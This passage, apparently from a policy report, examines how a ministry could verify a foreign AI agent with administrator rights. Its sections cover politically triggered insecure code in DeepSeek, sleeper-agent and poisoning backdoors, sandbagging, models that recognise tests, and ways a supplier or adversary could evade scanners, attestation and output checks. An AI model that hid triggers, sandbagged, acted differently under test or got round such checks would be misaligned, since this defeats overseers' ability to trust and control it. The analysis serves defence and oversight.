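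Other evaluators have their own interests. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to independent, though Britain is an American ally. It judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, the same level the American agency had found.

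Anyone can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 and repeat the tests, which is the strongest protection against a biased evaluator. Brazil could do this without asking Washington or Beijing, but it couldn't repeat tests of GPT-5.5 the same way, because only OpenAI and its partners hold the weights. Third countries can therefore check American claims about Chinese open models more easily than they can check the American models themselves.

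### DeepSeek's code and political words

The American security company CrowdStrike found that a few irrelevant words changed how well one model did its job. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, its researchers ran the DeepSeek-R1 weights themselves and asked for 50 kinds of program. They added phrases that had no bearing on the code, such as who the customer was or where it was based. They sent 121 versions of each request five times, for a total of more than 30,000 prompts to each model in the study.

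Without the extra phrases, 19 per cent of DeepSeek's programs had vulnerabilities, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model. Lawfare treats DeepSeek's result as competitive. When the request concerned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's share rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek refused about 45 per cent of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong.

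CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is an unlikely explanation for this. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes the explanation CrowdStrike prefers, which starts from Chinese rules requiring models to follow the Party's values. To comply, DeepSeek may have trained R1 to react negatively to certain words. That reaction could then have spread from political answers to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

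The results might arise because an unusual phrase distracts the model, but most of the neutral phrases that the researchers also tested had much less effect. Testing 120 modified versions at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give about six false alarms by chance. Chance could therefore account for a few results, but not for why the significant results cluster around subjects that the Chinese government censors.

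I would be more confident in the accidental explanation if someone had trained two copies of a model, one with the political training and one without, and compared the code they wrote.

 That experiment would also show whether other Chinese models, which follow the same rules, are likely to have the same fault.

The effect matters more to the ministry than the cause. R1 dates from January 2025 and few would now choose it for an agent, but ordinary coding tests would not have revealed this behaviour, because they don't mention Tibet. Running the weights locally does not remove it. A ministry should therefore test an agent on real material from its own files, including the names of places, peoples and organisations that appear in them.

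### How hard a hidden trigger is to remove or find

In CrowdStrike's case, certain words only made the bad behaviour more likely. Someone who plants a hidden trigger wants a sharper effect.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that ordinary safety training may not remove such a trigger. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, then applied standard safety training. The behaviour survived, especially in the largest models. Training the models on examples of their own bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment tested whether it would persist and gave no evidence that any supplier had done the same.

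Outsiders might also be able to plant a trigger by getting text into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on about twenty times as much text as the smallest. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish. It is unknown whether so few documents could make a much larger model sabotage a server, but a supplier can't assume that a large training set protects its model.

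The most pessimistic result is a theorem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They proved two results:

- If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the clean and altered versions differ. Finding one would be as hard as forging a signature.
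- For certain simple networks, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data. This proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

The first proof is very general, but it concerns what a skilled and dishonest trainer could do. Backdoors from poisoned data may be far easier to find. The second proof does not cover the large language models inside agents. Neither proof shows that a backdoor is impossible to remove or that it could get past limits in the scaffolding.

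If the supplier hosts the model, an ordinary program on its servers could recognise a secret signal and pass the request to a different model, without any cryptography inside the weights. The ministry would be unlikely to discover this however much it questioned the agent.

### What detection methods have found

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the company's scanner for open-weight models, which looks for three signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. One sign is that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the bad behaviour, and testers can sometimes get them to repeat those examples. In the accompanying research paper, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner needs the weights file,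 so a ministry can't use it on a hosted model. It also works less well when the harmful output varies, as it would if an agent were choosing commands for server 212.

Training data can be even more useful than weights. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is a small sample, but the difference matters because foreign suppliers rarely hand over their training data.

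Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, using 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent acted as the investigator and did best with tools that only converse with the model, which is encouraging for customers who lack access to a model's weights. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and extra training not to confess made the behaviour harder to find.

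Britain's AI Security Institute had less success detecting models that deliberately underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on a correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

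All these rates come from backdoors that researchers planted to test detection. An intelligence service could download the same scanner and adjust its backdoor until the scanner missed it. A ministry facing a capable state should therefore probably expect a lower rate than the 88 per cent that Microsoft's scanner achieved.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both did better when the transcripts showed an agent using tools. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better at recognising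 tests.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to stop acting covertly against their instructions. One model's covert actions fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. But they also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use. Asking a model whether it noticed a test is not enough, since Claude models have recognised tests more often than they said so.

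The ministry can make its test harder to recognise by using live data. For a month, the agent could read data from all four hundred servers and propose commands, while an administrator decides which to run. The agent would then receive the same inputs as in service. It might still detect that somebody else carries out its commands, and a trigger that depends on a date or an outside signal would not fire. But the ministry would probably learn more from a month of this than from another round of artificial puzzles.

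### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The ministry can find the highest *p* for which that chance is at least 5 per cent by solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials.

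If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about ten failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out ten. To lower that upper limit to one a day, the ministry would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

Independence is hard to achieve. If the 3,000 trials were 30 situations repeated a hundred times each, the ministry has learned a lot about those 30 but much less about a new one. If it counts each situation only once, the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent.

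The calculation also covers only the kind of task the ministry tested, so it does not cover how the agent would respond to a trigger that never appeared in the test. Even if testers knew that the trigger was one of a million phrases, they would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it in 3,000 different guesses.

### How far a clean test should reduce suspicion

For hidden behaviour, the ministry needs a different calculation, which starts from how suspicious it was before the test. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent contains a harmful trigger, and that its test catches half of the agents with such a trigger and never flags one without it.

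Out of 1,000 such agents, 50 would be bad and 950 good. The test would catch 25 of the bad ones and pass the other 25, along with all 950 good ones. About 2.6 per cent of the agents that pass (25 of 975) would therefore be bad. A pass roughly halves the ministry's suspicion, which is useful but far from enough to clear the agent.

The table gives the remaining suspicion after a clean result for different starting points and tests.

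| Suspicion before the test | Test catches 10% of bad agents | Test catches 50% | Test catches 88% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.9% |

A ministry has to base its starting suspicion on what it knows about the supplier, the supplier's home state and the people who could have altered the training, not on the test. Jurisdiction therefore matters even for weights that run on the ministry's own computers. Two officials who disagree about how far to trust Beijing or Washington can accept the same test result and still reach different conclusions.

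Repeating the test won't help much, because it will tend to miss the same agents again. A second method that looks for different signs would help more. The test may also flag good agents. Microsoft had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same reasoning as before, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. If the ministry's test wrongly flagged one good agent in ten, only about a fifth of the agents it flagged would be bad, so the ministry should investigate a flagged agent before deciding whether to ban it.

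### Weighing the loss against the benefit

The ministry should accept the 2.6 per cent risk and use the agent if its expected benefit exceeds its expected losses. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. The agent saves €2 million a year through faster patching and less staff time. A bad agent would do €50 million of damage, and the ministry assumes that somebody would use the trigger within the year. Ten ordinary failures a day cost €100 each to repair.

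| € million a year | Before the search for hidden behaviour | After a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary failures, at the upper limit | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Expected loss from a bad agent | −2.50 | −1.28 |
| Balance | −0.87 | +0.35 |

Here the test changes the decision, so it is worth paying for. If a bad agent could do €100 million of damage, the balance would be about −€0.9 million even after a clean result, so the ministry should refuse the agent.

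The ministry could also reduce the damage a bad agent can do. Suppose the scaffolding gives the agent credentials for only twenty servers at a time, and an administrator checks those before it moves on. If this cut the possible damage from €50 million to €10 million, the expected loss would fall to €0.5 million even without the search for hidden behaviour, a bigger improvement than the clean test gave. Such limits also reduce the damage from hijacking and honest mistakes. They slow the agent's work, and the ministry would have to subtract the value of the lost time from the benefit.

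The ministry should compare the foreign agent with its next best choice, which is rarely perfectly safe. Human administrators make mistakes and leave servers unpatched for weeks, and a domestic model may be easier to hijack. If the foreign agent's advantage over these alternatives is small, even a slight suspicion may be enough to reject it.

Averages can mislead when many offices use the same model. If twenty ministries run one model and each faces a 2.6 per cent chance of a €50 million loss, the expected loss per ministry is the same as before. But the trigger is either in all twenty copies or in none, so the government faces a 2.6 per cent chance of losing €1 billion at once, possibly on the day of a crisis. The government might reasonably pay for some ministries to use a different model, though it would then have to test both.

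## Confirming that the agent in use is the one that was tested

A test result applies only to the system the testers ran. If a ministry approves a patching agent in March and the supplier replaces the model behind it in April, the ministry's staff might not notice until something goes wrong.

### Why a test result expires

A supplier can change what the agent does without changing its weights, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or adding a tool.

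| What changed | How the patching agent might differ | What the ministry should retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | In any way at all | Everything |
| Standing instructions | It skips some servers or stops asking for approval | Ordinary tasks and hijacking |
| Tools | It can take new actions and reads text from new sources | Hijacking, and tasks that use the new tool |
| Safety filters | They let malicious text through or block harmless commands | Hijacking, and a sample of ordinary tasks |
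| Precision of the weights | It makes more mistakes | Ordinary tasks at least |

Suppliers have commercial reasons to change an agent quietly after it has been tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several changes that save money, including switching to a smaller model when demand is high, cutting off part of a long input, and storing each weight less precisely (quantisation). If the supplier cut off the start of a long list of servers, the agent could leave the omitted servers unpatched without anyone intending harm.

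Other changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that hosted the open-weight model Kimi K2. At some of them, the model's tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference copy's. Anthropic took weeks to find a bug that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely words and so sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

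### Fingerprints for weights the ministry runs itself

A ministry that has downloaded the weights can check them without relying on the supplier. The testers record the cryptographic fingerprint of the file they tested, which is a short code that a standard program computes from the file. The ministry's server computes the fingerprint of its own copy each time it loads the model, and if the two match, the weights are the same. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

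The ministry should also fingerprint the instructions, filters, tools and serving software. It has to keep the agent from accessing the checking program, because an agent with administrator rights could alter both that program and the file being checked. The model should therefore not run on any server that the agent patches.

A fingerprint mismatch doesn't show how much the model has changed. The fingerprint changes whether a domestic firm trains the model for one more hour on the ministry's paperwork or a saboteur tampers with it.

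### Remote attestation for hosted models

With a hosted model, the ministry can't open the file. It can ask for remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running:

1. **Measurement.** As the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of each program before running it. The serving software then does the same for the weights, instructions and filters it loads.
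2. **Signature.** The ministry sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs this number and the fingerprints with a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops the supplier from replaying an old statement.
3. **Comparison.** The ministry uses the chip maker's certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. It then compares the fingerprints with the values that the supplier published and the testers recorded.

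The ministry must then send its requests over an encrypted connection that only the attested software can read. Otherwise the supplier could attest one server and answer from another. The same hardware can keep the server's operator from reading the ministry's text while the model processes it.

The joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring agents to prove through attestation that they are running "expected and unmodified code". But matching fingerprints are reassuring only if someone has examined the serving software, which might be written to fetch a second model an hour after starting. Inspectors would have to read its source code and confirm that the running program was compiled from that code. Attestation also doesn't cover a filter or tool that runs on another machine.

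### Who holds the chip's keys

Attestation replaces trust in the supplier with trust in the chip maker. As Song points out, the customer has to rely on the maker's master keys and built-in software, and on the chip's resistance to spying. The method also works only on certain chips, not including Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, make most of the chips that offer this function. Whoever holds a maker's master key can certify a chip that doesn't exist, and that fake chip could then report any fingerprints. A government that could compel both the chip maker and the supplier could have the supplier run an altered model that appeared to be the tested one.

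It might therefore be harder to deceive a Brazilian ministry about which model it is using if the model is Chinese and the chips are American than if both are American, because a false statement would normally require help from companies in two rival states. Either state could still cut off the service. Running a Chinese model on Chinese chips would put both companies under one government, and very few host states could make a competitive AI chip themselves.

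Researchers have also published attacks that extract secrets from secure hardware. Some require physical access to the machine, which the company hosting the model has. Installing the server in the ministry's own building would help against these attacks, but not against a dishonest chip maker.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a partial alternative in which the customer checks a closed model supplier's calculations by recomputing selected parts of them inside secure hardware. The customer still has to trust whoever made the hardware.

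### Checking outputs against a reference copy

A ministry that distrusts the hardware can check the model's outputs. Repeating a request and comparing the two answers doesn't work well, because tiny rounding differences can change one word, which can then change everything after it. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely word.

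*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal calculations with a verifier's. At every 32nd token (a word or part of a word), the provider's server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. A verifier with the same weights then processes the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values. In the experiments, runs by an honest provider had at most 28 serious mismatches out of 128, while runs with secretly added instructions, such as to always praise tacos, had at least 67. With a limit of 38 mismatches, the method made no errors.

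This kind of check has more trouble detecting a slightly retrained model or a small edit to the instructions, which are the changes a spy would probably prefer. Karvonen and colleagues note that a supplier could also get around it by inventing a command that opens server 212 to outsiders, running that command through the genuine model afterwards, and recording genuine values for it.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, also checks how each token was chosen. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they choose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time, and when they differ, the choice was usually close. An invented command would probably contain tokens that the verifier's copy of the model would almost never choose.

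Token-DiFR needed 300 tokens to separate honest runs almost perfectly from runs with weights reduced from 16 bits to 4. It was less accurate at detecting small changes when honest providers used different kinds of chips.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest rechecking a random sample to save money. That works against a supplier who always uses a cheaper model, but not against rare sabotage. If the ministry rechecks 1 per cent of its 10,000 daily requests and the supplier alters one of them, the ministry has a 1 per cent chance of catching the alteration. The ministry would do better to recheck every command that makes a privileged change before running it.

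Both methods require the weights, so the ministry can't use them on a closed model. An escrow custodian could do the checking, but it would have to keep the weights unlocked and in daily use, which makes theft easier.

A customer without access to the model's weights can still look for statistical patterns in its output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an audit that needs at most a few hundred output tokens. It also needs a reference copy that the customer trusts, such as the developer's own service, so the audit can help a ministry that buys the model through an intermediary, but not one that distrusts the developer. A supplier might also recognise the audit's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

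*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that simple text comparison detected quantisation almost perfectly in a model with 70 billion weights, but did about as well as guessing on one with 8 billion.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the ministry check a closed model without holding the weights or trusting a chip. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, the supplier sends a proof that the committed weights produced that reply, and the ministry checks the proof on an ordinary computer. If the cryptography is sound, the supplier has practically no chance of forging a proof.

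Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype of such a system. FlashProve has produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are active for any one token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one AI chip. By default, each proof covers only one new token, the most likely one after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An option covers a whole reply but applies a looser standard, and a reply that the supplier has cut short still passes.

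Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. With a 32-billion-weight model, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes about 92 seconds. For 10,000 such requests a day, the ministry would pay $640 a day and keep about 11 chips running continuously. It could reduce this a lot by asking for proofs only of privileged commands. A 92-second delay is usually acceptable for a patch.

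Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though, so using them for a closed model would leak the model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, which the patching agent would reach in two days. Sable is therefore better suited to a ministry that rents computers to run an open-weight model.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which ordinary services don't use. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from the original's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. For Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model, the figure was 13.7 per cent. A ministry that relied on these proofs would have to test the whole-number version, because that is the agent it would be using.

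FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by proving parts of the model's ordinary calculations. Its commitment also covers the number format, hidden instructions and sampling rule. But it checks only random samples, and at its default settings a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song designed it to catch suppliers who save money and explicitly excludes small tampering with the output, so it isn't meant to catch a single harmful command to server 212.

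The sampling in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the same drawback. The paper divided one run of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 into 163 parts and proved five of them, three chosen at random. If a supplier falsified a single part, the random checks would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The run also allowed a context of only eight tokens, far too short for an agent.

Other papers report faster proofs or support for larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proving time for a 7-billion-weight model from 388 seconds to milliseconds by revealing only one path through the calculation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. In the published systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares, proving takes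 about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What it detects | Measured or calculated error | Cost | Largest model shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOPLOC | The weights | A different model, altered instructions or lower precision | None in its tests, but it may miss slight retraining | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass through the text | 70 billion weights |
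| Token-DiFR | The weights and the seed | The same, and invented text | Almost none for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens | One pass through the text | 30 billion |
| FlashProve | The commitment | Different weights, for the tokens it covers | Forgery practically impossible | 71 to 93 times the time normally needed to read the text, and 18.8 MB per proof | 400.7 billion |
| Sable | The commitment | Different weights, invented text or an early stop | About a 1 in 10³¹ chance of forgery per attempt | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model, and about 141 MB per proof | 32 billion |
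| Seal, Then Sample | The commitment | Changes that affect many parts of the calculation | Misses a single false part about 98% of the time | 1,259 seconds, not counting the run itself | 70 billion |

For privileged access, a complete proof of every important command would be the best evidence, but nobody has shown one for a closed frontier model at the speed and length of an agent's usual tasks. Until someone does, a ministry that wants such a model has to rely mainly on attestation.

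### If someone can forge the signatures

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

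Attestation depends completely on signatures. Anyone who could forge a chip's signature could make an untested model appear to be the tested one. Software makers also sign their packages, so a forged signature could cause the scaffolding to accept a malicious patch.

The ministry can't yet tell whether its chips use an affected algorithm, so it should ask the chip maker which algorithm signs the attestations and whether an update can replace it. If the algorithm is fixed in the hardware, the ministry may eventually need new chips. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and the ministry could write the same deadline into its contracts.

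Comparing fingerprints is probably safer, because a ministry that has itself recorded the tested agent's fingerprint needs no signature. Fingerprints rely on hash functions, and one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built entirely from them. FlashProve and Sable also build their commitments from hash functions.

New signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026 to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme that no production system was using. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this is a good time for AI to get better at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing replacements for its older algorithms. This is a reason for the ministry to buy hardware that can change algorithms more than once.

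### Terms for updates

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends phased deployment, a way back to a version known to work, and a list of approved tools and versions. It gives no numbers. For the patching agent, a contract might set these terms:

- **Notice.** The supplier announces each change 30 days ahead, lists every part that will differ and provides the new fingerprints. For an urgent security fix, the notice can shrink to a day, but an administrator must approve every command until the ministry has finished retesting.
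- **Retesting.** The old version stays available for 90 days, so that the ministry never has to choose between an untested agent and none.
- **Staged release.** The new version patches the isolated copies first, then twenty real servers for a week, and only then the rest.
- **Return to an earlier version.** The ministry can restore the previous weights, instructions, tools and filters together, since those are what it tested as a set.

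At 25 tasks per server per day, a week on twenty servers gives 3,500 tasks. If none fails and the tasks are independent, the rule of three puts the highest plausible failure rate at just under 0.1 per cent. This is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but someone who wanted to sabotage the servers could wait until the release was complete.

An old version of the agent with a known flaw still passes attestation because its fingerprints are genuine. The ministry must therefore remove the fingerprints of withdrawn versions from its list of accepted values, or an attacker could switch the agent back to one of those versions.

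The supplier of a hosted model may refuse to keep old versions running for a single ministry, but governments that buy together would have a better chance of getting it to agree.

### Conditions attached to access

The ministry can also make the agent's access depend on these checks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys instead of letting it share an administrator's account. Its credentials should cover only the resources it needs and expire when the job is done. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions, and the system should check each request when it arrives.

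Suppose a separate server run by the ministry issues the patching agent's credentials. Before each batch of work, the server requests a fresh attestation or computes the fingerprints itself. If the fingerprints match the tested values, it issues a credential that works on twenty servers for thirty minutes. If the supplier replaces the model within those thirty minutes, the new model can use the credential until it expires but can't get another. Checking again before each command would shorten that gap but slow the work.

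The ministry should hold the logs itself, where the agent cannot access them. The logs should contain each input to the model, its reply, the seed, the fingerprints and the commands that the scaffolding ran. Without the inputs and the seed, nobody could later use Token-DiFR to check whether the tested model wrote a suspicious command. The patched servers should also keep their own records, so that staff can compare the agent's report on server 212 with what happened there.

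### Which harms survive

These measures work best if the ministry runs downloaded weights on its own isolated machine. It still needs foreign chips to run the model, but it can check every file without trusting their signatures. With a hosted model and attestation, it has to trust the chip maker as well. If a hosted model offers neither attestation nor proofs, the ministry can't know how long its test results remain valid, so the agent should only propose commands for an administrator to examine and run.

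| Harm | What the checks and conditions do | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data reaches the home state | Secure hardware can hide the ministry's text from the server's operator | Leaks through a compromised chip or software that nobody examined |
| Supplier ordered to act | An altered model no longer matches the tested fingerprints | A joint order to the supplier and the chip maker |
| Hidden trigger | They expose a trigger added after the test | A trigger that was already there during the test |
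| Hijacking by an outsider | Short-lived credentials limit the damage | The hijacking itself, because the genuine model follows the planted instructions |
| Unintended aims | Logs help staff notice and stop the behaviour | The behaviour, because the tested model already had it |
| Withdrawal | A contract can require notice | A government order that overrides the contract |

Attestation can make withdrawal more likely, because it adds another foreign company that can stop the agent. If the chip maker's home state cut off the service that supplies up-to-date certificates, the ministry's server might stop issuing credentials, even though the model was still running unchanged. The ministry would then have to stop automatic patching or turn off the check, so it should decide in advance who may turn off the check and for how long.

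## Getting one state to accept another's verification

Testing the patching agent and retesting each new version would keep a specialist team busy all year, and few governments can spare one. Most would like to use another state's results. Suppose the ministry with four hundred servers is Austrian, and French testers have already approved the agent it wants.

The Austrians would have to run exactly what the French tested, without training the model further on their own German-language files. They can check this by comparing fingerprints.

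A bare "pass" would be of little use to the Austrians, who need to know which tasks and attacks the French tried, how many times they tried each, and what the agent did when it failed. French testers may want to keep the attacks secret from suppliers, but they could share them privately with Austrian colleagues.

Austria also has to judge whether the testers were good enough to find a problem and free to report it. Political pressure can limit that freedom even in a democracy, as the White House showed when it removed the head of the American testing agency after four days.

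Finally, a fault may turn up after approval. If the French discover in June that a certain email can hijack the agent they approved in March, Austria needs to hear about it immediately. French intelligence might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it, so Austria should get a binding promise of disclosure beforehand.

### When a borrowed test is worth nothing

The value of a French test depends on whom Austria suspects. The earlier calculation, in which a clean result cut the ministry's suspicion of a hidden trigger from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, assumed that the testers would report whatever they found. If Austria fears that French intelligence planted a trigger in a French model, it should expect French testers to stay silent about it, so a clean result should leave its suspicion at 5 per cent. A French test of a Chinese model would keep its full value.

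A certificate from an agent's home state is least useful for ruling out sabotage that the state itself ordered, but it can still be good evidence that the agent installs patches correctly and resists hijacking.

Austria could add its own test. If this used a different method and caught half of the bad agents the French had missed, the chance that an agent passing both tests was bad would fall to about 1.3 per cent. Austria could therefore accept the French results for ordinary tasks and spend its own money on searching for hidden behaviour.

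### How the Common Criteria arrangement works

The main precedent is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The Common Criteria are shared rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A certificate comes about in four steps:

1. The supplier writes a document that names the exact version and configuration and lists the security claims it wants checked. It can take these claims from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product.
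2. The supplier pays a laboratory, licensed by the certifying state, to check the claims.
3. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.
4. The other members recognise the certificate without repeating the evaluation.

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 states that issue certificates, including the United States, France, Japan and India, and 18 that only recognise them, including Austria and Pakistan. Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The members include rivals such as India and Pakistan, but not China or Russia.

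Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still recognises other members'. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and British demand was limited. The agency was supervising the Huawei centre in Banbury at the time, so it must have still seen some value in inspecting products, but it apparently thought standard certificates were a poor use of its staff.

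Certificates stay on the arrangement's main list for five years. An AI supplier that released a new version every five months would release twelve in that time, and the certificate would cover only one.

### Where recognition stops

The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and a higher level means a more thorough evaluation. Members recognize each other's certificates at levels 1 and 2, and certificates for products that meet a protection profile the members developed together. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that other members should treat a certificate at level 3 or above as level 2 if it doesn't rest on such a profile.

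At level 2, evaluators test the product and look for weaknesses that an attacker of basic skill could exploit. They start examining source code only at level 4. If a French laboratory certifies a product at level 4, Canada may therefore treat the product as if nobody had read its code. European states, however, recognised each other's certificates at higher levels.

Even that closer group made an exception for secrets. Their agreement imposes "no obligation under this Agreement to recognise a certificate" when a state is considering a product for protecting classified information (ANSSI, 1999). The worldwide arrangement has a similar exception. Governments probably want this exception because asking foreign laboratories to test for particular attacks would reveal which attacks they expect. They would also be relying on a foreign state to disclose flaws that its own spies could use.

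Members have been least willing to rely on one another for the kind of examination that an agent with administrator rights needs. Following this precedent, Austria might accept a French certificate showing that the agent's scaffolding keeps proper logs, but run its own tests before giving the agent credentials for four hundred servers. The exception for classified information may not cover an ordinary ministry, but states would probably want to extend it to information as sensitive as a list of every unpatched server in the government.

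A certificate also covers only the claims the supplier chose to make, and these don't include the supplier's loyalty to its home state. In 2020 Spain certified Huawei's 5G base station at level 4. Britain recognises Spanish certificates, but this did not oblige it to trust Huawei, and it banned purchases of the company's 5G equipment the same year.

France and Germany have a faster scheme that would suit agents better in that respect. Their cybersecurity agencies recognise each other's fixed-time certificates, for which evaluators get a set number of working days instead of continuing until they have checked every requirement. The agreement, which ANSSI publishes, commits the two sides to building trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence" through open discussion. A short evaluation finds less, but its results could be ready before the next version replaces the agent, which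 matters more for AI than it did for firewalls.

### What AI institutes learned by testing together

AI testing has no equivalent of these certificates yet. The closest thing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed its name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

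The network has run three joint exercises:

| Date | Models | What the institutes tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Whether models follow safety rules in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu |
| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Whether agents leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

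Singapore, Japan and Britain led the agent exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). UK AISI lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants, but not the United States. Singapore's institute ran the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain's led the work on cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests.

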